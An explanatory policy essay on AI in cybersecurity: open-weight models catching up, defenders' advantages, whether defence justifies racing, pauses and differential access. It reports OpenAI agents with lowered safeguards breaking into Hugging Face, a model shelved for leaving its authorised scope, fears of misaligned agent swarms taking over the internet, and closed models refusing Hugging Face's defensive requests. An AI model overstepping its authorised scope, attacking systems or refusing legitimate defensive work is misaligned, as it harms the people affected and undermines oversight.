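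The warning is worth taking seriously because the agencies see intelligence that outsiders don't, but they published no evidence with it. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they ask organisations to put fewer systems online, patch faster, replace unsupported software, control who can log in and prepare for breaches. They also urge organisations to use AI in their defences, but they don't call for stronger models.

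People disagree about what happened once an open-weight model caught up. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, judged that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and wrote in the autumn that little seemed to have changed more than a month after its release. A wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. Disclosures are ambiguous evidence because their number rises when either defenders or attackers search harder.

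### What defenders have that attackers lack

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and cybersecurity, thinks defenders start with several advantages. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he points out that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more chips. Defenders also control the software, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Attackers usually see a program only after defenders have had that chance, and may not have the source code.

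Saxe also expects defenders to gain more from AI than the best attackers do. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds little to what it can achieve. This reasoning applies less to attackers with little skill, who could gain a lot. Writing in July, before the October disclosures, Saxe answered that AI good enough to write convincing scams had been available for years without transforming crime.

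His comparison of totals also leaves out large differences between defenders. Most of the chips belong to a few technology companies, and a small water utility can't use them to protect its pumps. The utility has to secure every system it runs, while an attacker can look for any utility that has left a system unsecured.

Low prices help such defenders more than a slightly stronger model would. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A defender could run DeepSeek about 45 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help most when each has some chance of catching the flaw, but they achieve nothing if the model can't understand it.

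Security practitioners gave similar advice in Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, said that companies worried about not having Mythos could run an existing model on their code and would find plenty to fix. Morgan Adamski of the consultancy PwC recommended that companies focus on the fundamentals whether or not they have access to the newest models.

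Many attacks don't depend on a software flaw. Axios cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees exploited a vulnerability. Better tools for finding flaws wouldn't have stopped the rest, but stricter rules about who can log in, and from where, might have stopped some of them.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet, protect administrators' accounts, watch continuously for intruders and keep tested backups. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh acknowledged none of this was new. These measures work the same way whether a person, an older model or a frontier model found the flaw.

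But Haigh also wants organisations to patch within hours, not days, which many will find difficult. Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to attack users who hadn't yet received the update. By then, defenders have already found the flaw and written the patch, so a stronger model would help them only if it got the patch to users sooner.

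### A program with 100 flaws

Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and nobody is adding new code. An older model can find 70 of them. A newer model can find those 70 and 20 more, and neither can find the last 10. Both sides use AI to search, and the defenders fix everything they find before the attackers start.

| Model the defenders use | Flaws left for attackers with the older model | Flaws left for attackers with the newer model |
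|---|---|---|
| Older | 0 | 20 |
| Newer | 0 | 0 |

Defenders who use the older model are fully protected from attackers who have only that model. If attackers obtain the newer one, the extra 20 flaws become a serious risk, because a single flaw may be enough to break in.

New code adds new flaws. If programmers add ten a month in the same proportions, the older model catches seven and the newer one nine. Defenders who rely on the older model therefore leave two more flaws each month that the newer model could find. After six months there are 20 + (6 × 2) = 32 of them. Defenders could find and fix all 32 after a single scan with the newer model, but they would need to keep using it to prevent another buildup. They could scan each month's code with it before release, so that attackers would never see the flaws it catches.

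In practice, a weaker model can find flaws that a stronger one misses. If two different older models each found 70% of the flaws independently, together they would find 91 of the 100 (100 × (1 − 0.3²)), one more than the newer model. But if the defenders had used only one of those older models, an attacker with the other would find 21 of the 30 flaws they had missed. Models trained on similar data probably miss many of the same flaws, so the true effect would be smaller. Still, defenders have good reason to run several of the models that attackers can download, including some that are weaker overall.

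### Access to a model that already exists

To remove the 20 flaws in time, defenders need access to the strongest model attackers can already use. This requires less than building a stronger model, because the attackers' model already exists. If it is open-weight, defenders can download it the same day attackers can. If attackers are misusing a closed model, its developer can offer it to defenders too.

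The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that restrictions on a model can hinder defenders more than limits on its capability. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but they refused because of their safeguards, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2. A stronger closed model with the same safeguards would have been no more useful.

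Defenders may need a model before attackers get it, because writing and installing patches takes time. For this reason, AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as preparation time. Even an open-weight developer can give defenders some of this time by restricting early access. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

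Defenders have this head start only while closed models are ahead of open-weight ones. If American companies stopped at today's level, open-weight models might catch up within four to seven months, and each later improvement would then reach attackers and defenders at the same time. Defenders would have those months to fix the flaws that today's models can find, but they would lose the advance warning about later models. That loss would matter if open-weight developers kept making rapid progress on their own.

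Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai made GLM-5.2 partly by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of stronger models, in this case GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports this unproven claim and says Z.ai didn't respond. If it is true, each new frontier model also improves the models that attackers can download a few months later.

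Some advocates ask for more than parity. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls on the United States to create and sustain "cyber overmatch", meaning clear superiority. A country might want that for military reasons, but defenders don't need it to find the flaws that attackers can find.

### A rival that builds in secret

Supporters of building stronger models can reply that nobody knows which models attackers can use. A rival government might already be hiding a better one. Defenders who match only the models they know about would then leave the extra 20 flaws unfixed without realising it.

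Companies have strong models before outsiders can use them. In August 2026, about a month before Astra's launch, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of security skill it defines. A government could keep a model hidden for longer. In June, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, said China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier AI.

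Later public tests of Chinese models suggest a larger gap, although they can't measure a secret model. Suppose the best published Chinese model is six months behind the American frontier, and its developer has an internal model three months ahead of the published one. The internal model would still be three months behind the frontier. The developer would need an internal model more than six months ahead of its published one to overtake the models American defenders can use.

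Building the stronger model as a precaution also has a downside. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival secretly has the newer model from the example. If nobody else builds it, an average of two extra flaws are open to attack (0.1 × 20). If a company builds it and open-weight models catch up six months later, attackers everywhere will have it. Defenders are then better off only if they have fixed more than 18 of the 20 flaws by then.

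Building the model looks better in this calculation if open-weight developers would have reached the same level just as soon without the company's help, because the model then gives defenders a head start they would otherwise lack. The calculation also counts every flaw as equally dangerous, whoever uses it, but a hostile government might do more damage with two flaws than criminals would with five.

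A defender can prepare for a secret model without having an equally strong one. Isolating important systems, limiting what each account can do and keeping backups offline all reduce the damage from a flaw that defenders haven't found. If a government has specific evidence that a rival possesses a stronger model, the case for matching it is much better, because an attacker can already use it. The mere possibility of such a model is a weaker reason, because however advanced a company's newest model is, a rival might be secretly building the next one.

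## Is defence a reason to advance the frontier or an excuse for racing?

Fear of a secret rival could justify building ever stronger models, so critics suspect that AI companies use defence as an excuse for racing they would do anyway. The companies reply that careful developers make everyone safer by staying near the frontier, and that they have themselves given up time and money for safety.

### How the developers make their case

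Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his company's strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says Anthropic tries to build AI carefully, publish its safety methods and make caution good for business, so that other companies will do the same. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it.

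Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he also thinks authoritarian states mustn't build advanced AI first, and that well-directed AI will be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse. Together, these views give a careful developer good reason to stay near the frontier. He acknowledges that, although a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

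OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which rapid AI progress gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI wants developers to put advanced AI into defenders' hands during this period, and governments to deal with much older problems, such as insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance. In August, more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Google, had backed a similar appeal, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*.

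According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, defenders are ahead because they can give AI agents direct access to their own code and can use frontier models while attackers rely on open-weight ones. OpenAI illustrates this with a graph in which defences stay flat until organisations begin scanning and patching continuously, then climb to the frontier and keep rising with it. OpenAI acknowledges that the curves are illustrative, and they are not based on measurements or forecasts.

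The defender's window is a good reason to use today's models quickly. It is a reason to build stronger ones only if open-weight models would otherwise catch up and close the window, which is the parity argument again. Most of what OpenAI asks for in the blueprint would be useful even if frontier progress stopped now.

### Buterin's plan for slowing down

Buterin supports defensive technology but does not conclude that anyone has to race. In January 2025, he proposed two rules he would support if AI risk was high and superintelligence might be five years away.

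He would start with legal liability, mainly for the people who use AI. Developers and the companies that offer it as a service would share responsibility because they have more money to pay for the damage from a disaster. He also suggested holding equipment owners liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. That would give every hospital and data centre a financial reason to improve its security, whichever model the attacker used.

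If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. A component in industrial AI chips would stop them from running unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its own army. Consumer devices would be unaffected.

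The same design would make it hard to exempt defenders. If a bank's security scanner runs on industrial chips, the pause that stops a developer's next training run would also cut off the scanner's computing power. People who expected to use Buterin's pause would therefore need defences that work without much AI, such as memory-safe software and clean indoor air.

Buterin regards both proposals as stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He wants to use the extra time to build defences against the ways an AI system might take over, which he lists as hacking computers, releasing a plague and manipulating people. He rejects the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then impose limits on China. He thinks any limits that prove necessary should apply equally to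 everyone.

### Selling protection from a threat you helped create

Mint's editorial calls the business model of OpenAI and Anthropic suspiciously convenient. Each company released a model that could find and exploit security flaws, then offered subsidised help to the newly exposed organisations. Mint argues that by racing to release faster and more independent agents, the companies increase a danger that only their own products can deal with.

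The companies' best reply is that they didn't create the flaws. Some that Mythos Preview found had been in widely used software for years, and any attacker skilled enough could have used them. Attackers can also get AI elsewhere. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says in Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) that criminals "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". If so, much of today's crime would continue even if companies withdrew their newest models.

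But Baker's point also weakens the case for building stronger models. If mid-tier models already cause much of the damage, defenders could prevent a lot of it with mid-tier models and better security habits. The reply doesn't work at all for the attack on Hugging Face, where OpenAI's own agents were the attackers.

Mint accepts that people need defences against AI-assisted attacks, and doesn't ask the companies to stop providing them. It asks whether the companies should be partly liable when their agents find a flaw that attackers exploit before anyone can patch it. Like Buterin's proposals, this would make a company pay for some of the danger it creates. It would also give the company more reason to help small organisations that can't afford its products.

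### When no defence is good enough

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, doubt that defence can keep up in every field. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they write that some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If they are right, we could learn little from success at patching software about whether defenders could cope with an engineered pathogen.

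Buterin answers that some biological defences work without anyone identifying the pathogen first. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each infected person would normally infect three others, and better air filtering halves this to 1.5. If 60% of people also wear masks and stay home when they test positive, and this cuts the infections each of them causes by 60%, the average falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96, which is below 1, so the outbreak shrinks. A more contagious pathogen would need stronger measures. Buterin's answer also assumes that people install the filters before an attack, but an attacker can choose when to strike.

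Barnett and Scher worry mainly that people will lose control of AI, a danger that secure software and clean air only partly address. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would eventually use it to halt frontier development until researchers had good reason to believe it could resume safely, which might take decades. In their judgement, the risk of losing control is low under this plan and high if companies continue with light regulation.

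Campaigners have been asking for a pause since at least March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months or more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them for this purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argues that current models are so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

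He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might continue, the world would lose large benefits, and he believes developers can build AI safely. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he had complained that some of the loudest people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme measures without enough evidence.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that some of Amodei's descriptions of his more worried critics were clearly strawmen. He also read Amodei as committing himself to the race because others would go ahead regardless. When Amodei returned to the subject in November, Mowshowitz objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risk very small without arguing for it.

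Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can build AI safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could. Barnett and Scher think researchers have little understanding of how these systems work and no robust way to control them, so on their view Amodei's condition for stopping is already nearly met.

### Lower safeguards in the name of safety

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that companies and some AI safety organisations cite an arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify using AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure before it meets established safety standards.

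Khlaaf and West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed that the risk from a nuclear plant should be no higher than the everyday risks people accept, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. Khlaaf and West argue that AI has no such agreed limit, so the people who build the systems are setting the limits themselves.

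Supporters of rapid deployment can answer that delay also harms people. A hospital that waits for a perfect patching tool stays exposed to flaws that an imperfect one would have fixed, and a human can reject a bad patch before installing it. The criticism is strongest where AI acts without such a check, as in the military systems that Khlaaf and West mainly discuss.

Two events from 2026 show why it also matters in software security. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 for vetted defenders, to refuse fewer security requests. It had a good reason to lower this safeguard, because refusals can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when it was attacked that July. But OpenAI says it had also reduced the safeguards on the models that attacked Hugging Face, to test their full hacking ability. That testing also had a defensive purpose, but it put outsiders at risk without giving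 them a say in whether the risk was acceptable.

### What happens if one company holds back

A developer's strongest reply to the charge of racing is that its own restraint might only change which developer reaches a new capability first. Suppose a careful company could give defenders a model with dangerous new hacking skills in January, and a careless rival will release a similar one to everybody in May. Defenders would have four months to use the careful company's model to find and fix flaws. If the company holds back, attackers still get the rival's model in May, and defenders lose that head start.

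The careful company may also cause its rival to release a model sooner. Suppose its success persuades investors to give the rival more money, and the rival releases its model in March. Defenders then have two months with the careful company's new model. If the careful company had held back, they would have had four months with an older one. They might prefer the four months if writing and installing patches takes them longer than finding flaws.

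Amodei accepts that leading companies speed up the field, so the dispute is about how much. He also says a company can set a good example without being in the lead, though less effectively. Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to compete for first place. He argues that Anthropic's strategy encourages other companies to imitate both its safety practices and its pursuit of superintelligence. This does more harm than good if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

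China is the usual example of a rival that wouldn't hold back. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest China already has models with similar hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. On that estimate, restraint by every American company would delay the threat by less than a year, unless Chinese developers depend on copying American models.

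None of this counts against a halt that everyone observes, because then no rival carries on, but such a halt is hard to get. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate, followed by an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. When governments won't slow down, companies have a better argument for continuing. But companies also make governments less likely to try a pause by telling them it is impossible.

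### A sincere argument can still be wrong

An executive may sincerely but wrongly believe that the company's lead protects people, or may repeat a sound argument mainly to raise money. Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from outside because its strategy depends on making caution profitable.

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model. The shares closed 15.9% higher, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WPXI. A cynic can call the announcement marketing, while Amodei can say that markets are rewarding responsible behaviour, as he hoped they would. The rise may also have had another cause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic joined a set of stock indexes that day, which forced some investment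 funds to buy its shares.

Self-interest can also produce useful defences. A commentary in CyberScoop argues that AI companies have reasons to invest in security, since they rely on the same open-source software as everyone else and want good publicity. But it warns that these incentives are limited, because a company wants to reduce its own liability and embarrassment, and securing a whole country is a government's job.

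The argument depends partly on how well a careful company understands what it has built. A company that reaches a dangerous capability first can give defenders a head start only if it recognises the capability and keeps the model under control. OpenAI did neither well enough in July. After the Hugging Face attack, its president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models".

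### Three tests of conduct

Outsiders can't observe executives' motives directly, but they can compare what companies do with what the defence argument would require. They can ask whether companies train stronger models when existing ones would be good enough, whether defenders get new models before everyone else, and whether companies slow down when defences are behind.

#### Would an existing model do?

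If defence were the main purpose, a company would first try to get the most out of its existing models. OpenAI did something like this in April 2026 with GPT-5.4-Cyber, an existing model adapted for defenders with skills such as analysing a program without its source code. *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that another OpenAI tool, Codex Security, had by then contributed to fixing more than 3,000 serious vulnerabilities. Those fixes all came before GPT-6 Astra.

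Both companies went on to train and release stronger models, but neither has published a comparison showing that defenders needed them. Such a comparison would have to give an older model and a newer one the same budget, scaffold and code. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a European review of 27 software projects, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. That result is impressive, but the reviewers used several frontier models, so it doesn't show how an older model would have done.

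On this test, defence doesn't explain the pace of training. This doesn't mean the companies are lying about defence, because they openly build general models for many other purposes. Anthropic, for example, says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for security, and its defensive argument was about what to do with the model once it existed.

#### Did defenders get it first?

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best evidence in the companies' favour. The company gave the model to selected defenders on 7 April 2026. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* reports that Anthropic said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". These defenders therefore had the model for about eight to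 twelve weeks before the hold ended.

A Lawfare article compares this kind of restricted release to a quarantine that buys time. That time helps only if defenders have the staff to use it, and those with the fewest staff were mostly outside the programme. Hospitals, school districts and water utilities often can't run such models themselves, so OpenAI proposes to reach them through security contractors. TechInformed notes that this makes the contractors responsible for more of the oversight.

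OpenAI has done less well on timing. It gave Astra to members of its Daybreak programme before other organisations, and has since provided its security models to NATO and to national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. But it announced its $1 billion for frontline defenders on 3 September, the same day it began releasing Astra. A small utility that first heard of the help that day had no head start and had to rely on the safeguards in the public version of the model.

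#### Did anyone slow down because defences were behind?

Both companies delayed work in 2026, which put them at some disadvantage. Their reasons matter because a company may pause to fix its own model without considering whether outside defenders are ready.

| When (2026) | Company | What it did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Held back Mythos | To let defenders patch important software first |
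| August | OpenAI | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Safety work after the Hugging Face attack |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
| September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic | Put off training its next model until at least January | Better security and alignment |

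Only the Mythos decision was about giving outside defenders time. The others were mainly about whether the companies could control and protect their own models. Doubt about that is a good reason to pause, and some would say a better one, but pausing for that reason doesn't show that a company would wait for hospitals to finish patching.

OpenAI's delays also had limits. The Wall Street Journal reported the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, but AISI had tested a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra, before the end of the year. In Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that pacing doesn't mean stopping, and that OpenAI now prepares a written safety case before certain training runs likely to make a model much more capable.

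Amodei's September essay came closer to tying speed to defence. He called for slower progress so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and in November it released two more models. These releases were consistent with his view that pacing didn't require an end to training or technical progress, but they give an idea of how fast the frontier can still move under pacing.

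### The delay of November 2026

Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay in the second essay. He calls it substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, Anthropic is giving up about an eighth to a quarter of its lead over China.

The six-week pause looks smaller beside Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If all progress doubled in speed and then stopped completely for six weeks, Anthropic would still advance about 77% further in a year than it used to (46 × 2 / 52 ≈ 1.77). The pause is also only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*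 (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing, while dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to working on safety and security.

Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, as Tech Trenches complains, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. But the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filings for its stock-market listing. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes there was a real delay.

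### Proposals for common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that all developers agree not to cross certain capability limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not specify a first limit or a date. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman endorsed such common limits. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they cited the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's September pause as a reason for shared standards, which would let a company be cautious without falling behind competitors.

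They want to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. If a model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 1 / 0.25 = 4. This is the same perplexity the model would have if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time.

A limit on perplexity would apply to a general model whatever its intended use, so a company couldn't avoid it by calling the model defensive. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. They might also not reflect what a model learns from thousands of patching exercises. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity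 with other tests, which could detect these gains, but it hasn't said how anyone would enforce the limits.

Amodei's proposals have a similar weak point. He wants Congress to make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories. Developing a better way to teach a model to patch software could count as security work during the 14 days and still improve the next general model.

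## How can defensive work avoid advancing the frontier?

A foundation or government that pays for AI defence can choose projects that add little to general capabilities, though it can't control what a frontier company does with its own security research. The funder can pay to improve the scaffold around an existing model, to train a narrow model, or for data, testing and adoption. It can also help more defenders use existing models, or get developers to reserve computing power for defence. Each option gives up some protection and can still add something to general capabilities.

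### Improving the scaffold and leaving the model alone

A team can take an existing model and work only on the software around it. Most of the engineering in the AI Cyber Challenge was this kind of work, and one team came second with mid-tier models. This work doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't directly make any general model stronger.

Scaffolds can provide only limited protection, because they can give a model more attempts and better information but can't make it understand a flaw that is beyond its ability. They also go out of date quickly. Forethought accepts that the next generation of models may make a scaffold obsolete, but thinks it can still be worth building if the benefit comes at a critical time.

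How much defensive work advances general capabilities depends on which part of the scaffold a team improves. Code that turns a fuzzer's crash report into instructions for a model has little use outside security. But code that finds the relevant definitions in a large program, restarts a stuck agent or chooses between candidate patches would help almost any coding agent, including one that works on AI experiments. Team Atlanta made this kind of general improvement when it supplied two missing definitions, after which most of its agent's patches began to compile.

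A scaffold also produces records of successful work, which a developer can use as training data. Forethought counts this as an advantage, since better scaffolds can speed up collecting data for the next round of improvement. But the model stays fixed only as long as nobody trains on those records. Defenders can prevent some such training by running an open-weight model themselves, or by choosing a supplier whose contract rules out training on customers' data.

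### Training a narrow model

Narrow models for proteins and genomes show that defenders can get useful tools from training that teaches no programming or general reasoning. In software security, a team could train a small model only to rank functions by how likely they are to contain a flaw. Such a model can't investigate an unfamiliar program or explain a patch, so people or a general model must do that work. It may also rank functions less accurately than a newer general model.

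Whether a defensive project advances general capabilities depends partly on the model it starts from. A model trained from scratch on DNA has no general skills to strengthen, so it can contribute to general progress mainly through its design or training method. A security model built on a general one still has that model's general skills, and training on patching tasks may improve them. A funder could require the team to run the same general tests before and after training, as Suryanto and colleagues did for RedSage. If the scores rise, the team could keep the model private or change the training.

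### Paying for data, testing and adoption

Forethought suggests several ways to speed up a chosen application without waiting for general progress. People who want to automate research in a field can collect experts' working notes and conversations, which show how they reach their results. They can also write benchmarks, which give developers a target and sometimes let a model learn automatically. A prize for better benchmarks might help more than collecting data directly.

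Some obstacles have little to do with the model. Forethought recommends better interfaces, privacy protection for cautious users, and building trust in a tool before institutions urgently need it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) reports that an American programme called UPGRADE is spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building a simulated hospital network where staff can test patches without risk to patients.

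Work on adoption protects people only as well as the available tools allow, and it can displace other work. Forethought warns in its appendices that companies may invest less in an application once somebody else is paying for it, which would reduce the counterfactual effect. Forethought therefore favours applications that the market neglects.

A simulated hospital adds little to general AI capabilities if people use it to test software patches, but it becomes a training environment if a developer lets agents practise in it thousands of times. A benchmark with an automatic grader is even easier to repurpose for training, because the grade is already a verifiable reward. Adoption of defensive AI can also advance general capabilities, because new users pay fees for frontier models that can fund further development.

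Forethought prefers good datasets over scaffold improvements tied to one model, since a dataset will probably remain useful when the technology changes. This is sensible advice for defenders, but the same durability makes a dataset more useful to companies building general models.

### Publishing without feeding general models

Published security work ends up in general models, as the memorised patches on PatchBench show. But Luo and colleagues found that ordinary terminal work taught general skills about as well as patching did, so a published security dataset speeds up general progress only if developers couldn't easily get equally good material elsewhere. A small developer without access to a stronger model probably gains more from such a dataset than a frontier company, which can produce thousands of its own exercises.

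Scaffolds spread in similar ways. The finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge open-sourced their systems, so a hospital's contractor can adapt them, but the maker of a general coding agent can also copy the useful parts. Keeping the systems secret wouldn't stop people and companies from taking the knowledge elsewhere. AISLE's move to Cohere, for example, could bring its methods into general models.

A team that wants to help defenders can still choose what to publish:

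- **Patches without the records.** Users need the finished fix, but they don't need the dozens of steps an agent took to reach it. Those steps are what taught Qwen3-32B to explore code and test its changes. The cost is that other researchers can't study how the agent went wrong.
- **A testing service instead of the tests.** Developers submit a system and receive a score, while the exercises stay on the organiser's computers. Outsiders then find it harder to spot faulty exercises, and a developer that submits often can still tune its system to the score.
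- **Access by application.** Vetted defenders get the dataset or scaffold and agree not to pass it on. Small organisations may not have time to apply.
- **A licence that forbids training general models.** Such a licence wouldn't meet the usual definition of open source, which doesn't allow restrictions on what people use software for. It would also be hard to enforce, because companies rarely disclose their training data.
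- **Later publication.** If other developers build the same scaffold in the meantime, releasing it adds nothing to general progress. Defenders outside the team lose the use of it until then.

Experience with related measures isn't encouraging. BIG-bench, a large general benchmark, has a unique string of characters in its files so that developers can filter them out of training data. This works only if developers take care to do it, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 disclosed that parts of BIG-bench had got into the training set by accident. In the same year, Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating publicly within about a week. Neither case involved a defensive dataset, and access by application may work better with ten recipients than with thousands.

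A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on full patching records and another on the finished patches alone, then compare them on unrelated work. If the second copy improved much less, publishing only the patches would be an easy precaution. None of these choices limits a frontier company that does the defensive work itself, because its researchers already have the records.

### Giving defenders more access to an existing model

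Programmes such as Project Glasswing and Daybreak try to give defenders more use of a model's hacking skills than attackers get. Ee and Kraprayoon call this strategy *differential access*, a term they and their colleagues introduced in a May 2025 report. The report describes three approaches, with stricter ones for models that are better at hacking.

| Approach | Who gets the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
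| Promote access | As many defenders as possible, with help to adopt it | Early access and subsidies for companies that build security tools for critical infrastructure |
| Manage access | Vetted defenders, with different permissions | Security researchers may write test attacks while the developer monitors their use |
| Deny by default | A very small number of defenders | A government runs the model and carries out simulated attacks for other organisations |

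To choose between them, a developer scores the model's skill in several areas of security from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state). The highest score counts, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is treated as a 5. The developer then considers how safely each defender could use the model and how much damage an attack on that defender would cause.

Under managed access, makers of operating systems and major security products might get the model with almost no safeguards. A smaller security company could use it to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version. These limits reduce protection when they shut out organisations that need help. The 2025 report warns that attackers may steal the model or find an open-weight substitute while those organisations wait.

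By June 2026, Ee and Kraprayoon thought developers were paying too much attention to who could access their models. Restricted access delays a model's benefits and makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims, so Ee and Kraprayoon want defenders to make good use of the extra time it gives them. They propose a government-backed effort to choose priorities, turn models into usable tools and get those tools to the organisations that need them. It could set priorities by reach, since a cloud provider can protect thousands of customers at once, or by the consequences of an attack, which would put water and electricity first.

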